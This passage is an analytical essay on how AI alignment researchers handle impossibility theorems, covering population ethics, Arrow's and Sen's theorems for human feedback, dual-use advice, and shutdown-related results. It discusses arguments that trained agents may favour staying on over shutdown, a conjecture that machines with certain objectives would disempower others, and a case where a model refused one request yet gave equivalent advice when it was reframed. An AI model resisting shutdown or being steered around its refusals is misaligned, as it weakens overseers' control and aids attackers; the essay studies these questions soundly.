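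Brcic and Yampolskiy warn that some theorems have implicit assumptions that limit their use. One of their entries, the "no free lunch" theorem, depends on the assumption that every possible problem is equally likely. Under that assumption, all methods of learning from examples perform equally well on average. Few people believe the assumption is true of the world, so the theorem is no reason to stop comparing methods.

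### Ten works and four questions

Without a systematic study, a small sample can at least show what sorts of reasons theorists give. The ten works here are leading papers on shutdown, tiling and value inference, together with papers on theorems from ethics, voting and game theory that turned up in searches. The sample isn't random, and some of the works share an author, so the counts support no general rate. The questions are the same for each work:

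- Does it list all the premises?
- Which premise does it give up?
- Does it consider giving up others?
- Is its main reason that the premise is implausible, that dropping it costs little usefulness, that the resulting agent is easy to train, or that the mathematics becomes simpler? Or does it give no reason?

The papers from outside the three main topics need some explanation first.

### Ranking populations

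Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, is concerned with machines that weigh the welfare of different people, such as a system that allocates doctors' time. Programmers usually give such a machine an objective function, which scores every outcome and therefore ranks them all. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations satisfies certain ethical conditions. The simplest of his theorems that Eckersley presents has four:

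- Quality: some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- Inequality aversion: take any high, middle and low levels of welfare, and any group at the high level. For some larger group at the low level, it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups had the middle level instead.
- Egalitarian dominance: if everyone in an equal population is better off than everyone in another population of the same size, the equal population is better.
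- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make a population worse.

Suppose the excellent population in the Quality condition, H, has 1,000 people at level 100, and that levels 1 to 3 count as very low. The contradiction then takes four steps:

1. Raise everyone in H to 101 and add a large group at level 1. The result, M, is not worse than H. (Dominance addition)
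2. If the added group is the right size, a population E with the same number of people, all at level 2, is at least as good as M. (Inequality aversion)
3. Raising everyone in E to level 3 gives a better population, F. (Egalitarian dominance)
4. H is at least as good as F. (Quality)

By Transitivity, lines 2 to 4 make H better than M, which contradicts line 1.

Eckersley considers four ways to keep a complete ranking and rejects them all. The first is to say that present machines make decisions too small for such paradoxes to matter, but he thinks the same tensions already arise in ordinary bureaucracies. The second is to let the machine learn its ranking from people, but the theorem applies to any complete ranking, including a learned one. The third is to look for an exchange rate between total and average welfare, but a rate that seems sensible today might let one swamp the other in a much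 larger population. The fourth is to accept an unwelcome conclusion, as some philosophers do, but he calls this irresponsible while people disagree so much about which one to accept.

Eckersley himself proposes making the machine's objective uncertain. One version leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, apparently dropping Completeness, but a ranking with gaps must still fail one of the conditions because the four steps above never use Completeness. A gap does allow a milder failure, in which the machine leaves H and F unranked instead of ranking F above H. Eckersley calls this uncertain satisfaction. He has therefore weakened the ethical conditions as well as the ranking.

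He also proves that this requires uncertainty about at least two comparisons. He reads each condition as requiring a definite verdict, and the verdicts form a circle: M is at least as good as H, E as M, F as E, and H as F. If only one of these comparisons were uncertain, the other three would settle it by Transitivity.

In the other version, the machine assigns a probability to each comparison, such as 70% that one outcome is better. Every complete ranking breaks at least one step of a circle with n steps. The probabilities of breaking the steps therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 1/n or more. With four steps, the machine must assign a probability of at least 25% to some particular condition being violated.

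Eckersley gives two reasons for accepting uncertainty about a machine's objective. Uncertainty accurately describes the present state of ethics, and he conjectures that a powerful machine with a certain, open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, while one with an uncertain objective usually will not. He admits that an uncertain objective may not determine what the machine should do. The machine could then wait, ask a person or choose at random, but he thinks none of these is ideal.

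### Combining people's rankings

Companies train language models partly on human feedback. People compare answers, software fits a reward function to their choices, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. When people disagree, somebody has to decide how to combine their preferences. Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about this problem. Most people call it an impossibility theorem, but Arrow called it the "general possibility" theorem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

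Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies it to human feedback and lists four conditions on a method for combining rankings:

- Pareto: if everyone prefers one answer to another, so does the combined ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the combined ranking of two answers doesn't depend on what people think of a third.
- Transitivity: the combined ranking is transitive.
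- No dictator: there is nobody whose preferences always prevail.

With three or more answers, no method satisfies all four. One of Mishra's examples, with the answers relabelled, shows the difficulty.

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | X | Y | Z |
| 45% | Y | Z | X |
| 25% | Z | X | Y |

If we compare two answers at a time by majority vote, X beats Y with 55%, Y beats Z with 75%, and Z beats X with 70%, so the result isn't transitive. If we count first choices instead, Y wins. But this method violates independence, because if Z is withdrawn, its supporters switch to X, which then beats Y by 55 to 45.

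A further premise, called unrestricted domain, is that the method must work for every possible combination of individual rankings. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) lists it with the other premises. Mishra includes it in the definition of a combining method and leaves it off the list for Arrow's theorem.

Mishra concludes that nobody can use democratic feedback to align a model with everyone, and recommends models aligned with particular groups. The paper doesn't discuss dropping any of Arrow's conditions. Making the group smaller isn't enough to avoid the theorem, since three people with the three rankings in the table produce the circle. The recommendation works only if members of the group rank answers in similar ways, which means giving up the unlisted premise.

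Mishra also relies on a theorem by Amartya Sen, which shows that the Pareto condition can conflict with letting people decide private matters. Sen imagined two people, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it than have Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it. If Prude reads it, Prude loses the private choice not to read it, and if nobody reads it, Lewd loses the private choice to read it. If Lewd reads it, the outcome violates the Pareto condition, because both would have preferred that Prude read it.

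Mishra's example replaces the book with three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. The theorem is sound, but this example doesn't illustrate it. With the rankings Mishra gives, choosing the statement that the party isn't fascist respects both people's protected preferences, and there is no other statement that both people prefer to it.

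Other researchers have been readier to change Arrow's premises. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points to a huge literature on weakening them. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) change the setting. They describe each answer by its features and assume that people's preferences depend on a weighted sum of those features. For example, one person might care twice as much about accuracy as about brevity. They justify this by arguing that learning a reward function has this structure. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) instead uses a setting with distances between alternatives.

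Eckersley doubted that the theorem would constrain machines, because he thought it depends partly on people being unable to compare one person's preferences with another's, and machines might not have that limitation.

*The Deterministic Horizon* welcomes this variety and calls the choice of which axiom to relax "a first-class research question". Yet it also treats each of its sixteen results as prescribing a particular design, which for one result is evaluating systems along several dimensions. A theorem can't prescribe a design unless somebody has chosen which premise to drop.

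### Advice that an attacker can read

The language model Claude Opus 5.5 refused to tell a user how to make a coworker unhappy, but when asked what a coworker might do to make the user unhappy, it listed strategies that would serve either purpose. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* to ask whether an AI could find advice that helps only well-meaning people.

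They model a defender and an attacker in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Three conditions conflict:

- Maximal helpfulness: in every game, the AI tells the defender enough to work out her best strategy.
- Non-maximal harmfulness: in at least one game, it doesn't tell the attacker enough to work out his.
- No situational awareness: the AI's advice is public, because it can't tell who is asking.

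The proof assumes that the attacker can compute anything the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. In a large game, the hard part is finding which moves the best strategies use. The defender's best strategy reveals these moves for both sides, so the attacker only has to solve equations to find how often to make each one. Advice that always helps the defender therefore always helps the attacker too.

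Mattsson and colleagues show that any two of the conditions are compatible, as long as the attacker can't solve every game alone. The AI can advise the defender privately, advise everyone, or say nothing. They also consider what it would take to drop each condition. To give the AI situational awareness, companies could vet users or have it ask questions that only a real victim could easily answer, but attackers could learn to imitate victims. Companies could also make the advice less precise, but competition discourages them from selling a less useful product.

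The paper doesn't choose one of these, though judging by another of its models, a little less openness might be enough. That model has four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation lets the defender win in two and the attacker in the other two. If the AI always announces the situation, the defender wins half the time, which is no better than with no advice. If it announces only the situations that favour her, she wins three quarters of the time, and the attacker does no better than without the AI.

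### What the ten works do

| Work | Lists all premises | Gives up | Considers others | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) | in part | none for good | yes | – |
| Soares and co-authors (2015) | in part | none for good | yes | – |
| Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) | in part | relying on simplicity alone | yes | implausible |
| Eckersley | yes | a complete, certain ranking | yes | implausible |
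| Mishra | in part | alignment with everyone | no | none |
| Thornley (2024) | yes | none | yes | – |
| Thornley (2025) | in his 2024 paper | Completeness | yes | easy to train |
| Demski and colleagues | in part | trust through proof | no | simpler mathematics |
| Thorstad | yes | indifference to manipulating the button | in part | implausible |
| Mattsson and colleagues | yes | none | yes | – |

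Four of the ten papers leave open which premise to reject, and five of the other six give a reason for their choice. Three of those five call the premise implausible, one cites ease of training, and one cites simpler mathematics. None relies mainly on the claim that agents would lose little usefulness, though Thornley argues that the loss under his proposal is bearable. Only three of the six seriously consider rejecting something else.

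Eckersley clearly gives reasons for his choice. He states what he gives up, compares his response with others, and admits a drawback. Thorstad also gives reasons. He names critics of four of Thornley's conditions, sets those disputes aside, and explains why an agent that respects people would not be indifferent to disobeying them.

He gives an even more direct argument against a related theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have made it act optimally in training. Some of these functions may favour shutting down in a new situation. If the agent is patient enough, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state it can keep returning to gives a function that favours staying on. Both functions fit the training equally well, so by assumption they are equally likely. With more such states,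 the chance that the agent chooses shutdown can become as small as we like.

Thorstad objects that training affects how agents behave in new situations. If you have learned not to steal, you will probably leave an unattended albino snake alone even if you have never seen one, however many other things you could do with it. He cites evidence that current models similarly apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. This is a good reason to reject the assumption that all the reward functions are equally likely, although it doesn't show that models will have learned the right lesson about shutdown.

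Mishra's paper is harder to classify, but "none" seems the better answer. Mishra introduces Arrow's conditions as axioms that any reasonable method should satisfy, and never compares giving up one of them with giving up alignment with everyone. The paper could count as giving a reason if we read the whole argument as a defence of those conditions.

Demski and colleagues are a doubtful case for a different reason. They write that probabilistic reasoning offers "a possibility of much simpler tiling results". In other words, the new premise makes progress easier, so the table lists mathematical convenience. But someone who thinks capable agents will reason with probabilities anyway could read the same passage as a claim that the old premise was unrealistic. Demski has argued elsewhere that it was, so a table based on more of Demski's work would have a different entry.

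### Trying a premise out

A theorist might answer that this matters little, because you don't need a reason to drop a premise and see what happens. The physicists who discovered supersymmetry did not first argue that the usual algebra was wrong, and a demand for such an argument might have stopped them. Dardashti's advice to treat no-go theorems as invitations supports this attitude. Brcic and Yampolskiy likewise recommend using impossibility results to narrow down the options without committing to one.

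This is a good defence of exploratory work. A researcher who asks what would follow if a premise were dropped hasn't claimed that the premise is false. They need only some hope that the answer will be worth the effort, and mathematical convenience can provide that. Demski and colleagues call their results "mathematical sketches" and say that tiling theorems are a long way from yielding practical advice, so it would be unfair to ask them to prove that proof-based trust is a mistake.

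Sometimes the exploration itself gives a reason for the choice. A well-known theorem about fairness concerns software that predicts, for instance, who will repay a loan. Suppose that half of one group and a fifth of another will fail to repay. In each group, the software catches 80% of those who will fail, and 80% of the people it flags do fail. It must then wrongly flag 20% of the reliable borrowers in the first group but only 5% in the second. The error rates can't all be equal across the groups unless both fail to repay at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

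Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, slightly relaxed the requirement of exact equality and found that many models could then satisfy several fairness criteria. For example, if 45% of the second group will fail to repay, the software wrongly flags about 16% of that group's reliable borrowers, which some people may consider close enough to 20%. The results gave practitioners a reason to ask whether they needed exact equality, so Bell and colleagues didn't have to show in advance that it was too strict.

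The defence is inadequate when somebody uses the result to decide what to believe or do. Mishra advises companies to build models for particular groups, and Eckersley advises researchers not to use complete rankings in high-stakes applications. Both ask people to accept the consequences of giving something up, so both should compare their choice with the alternatives, but only Eckersley does.

Whether a theorist needs to justify dropping one premise rather than another depends on how the work will be used. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet all five of the paper's criteria for accepting correction in every environment it considers. It then investigates agents with several ranked rewards. That investigation doesn't require an argument that ranked rewards are better than preferential gaps. A company that wanted to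 deploy such an agent would need that argument, because the people affected would bear the risk if the company had dropped the wrong premise.

Exploration can also mislead if everyone explores in the same direction. Researchers tend to drop premises when the mathematics stays tractable without them, so after some years there may be many results without Completeness and few without Backward Induction. The lack of good designs that violate Backward Induction would then be weak evidence that none exist. Thornley, for example, gives only one sentence against violating that condition. That may have been enough to decide what to work on next, but not to rule out the option for designers.
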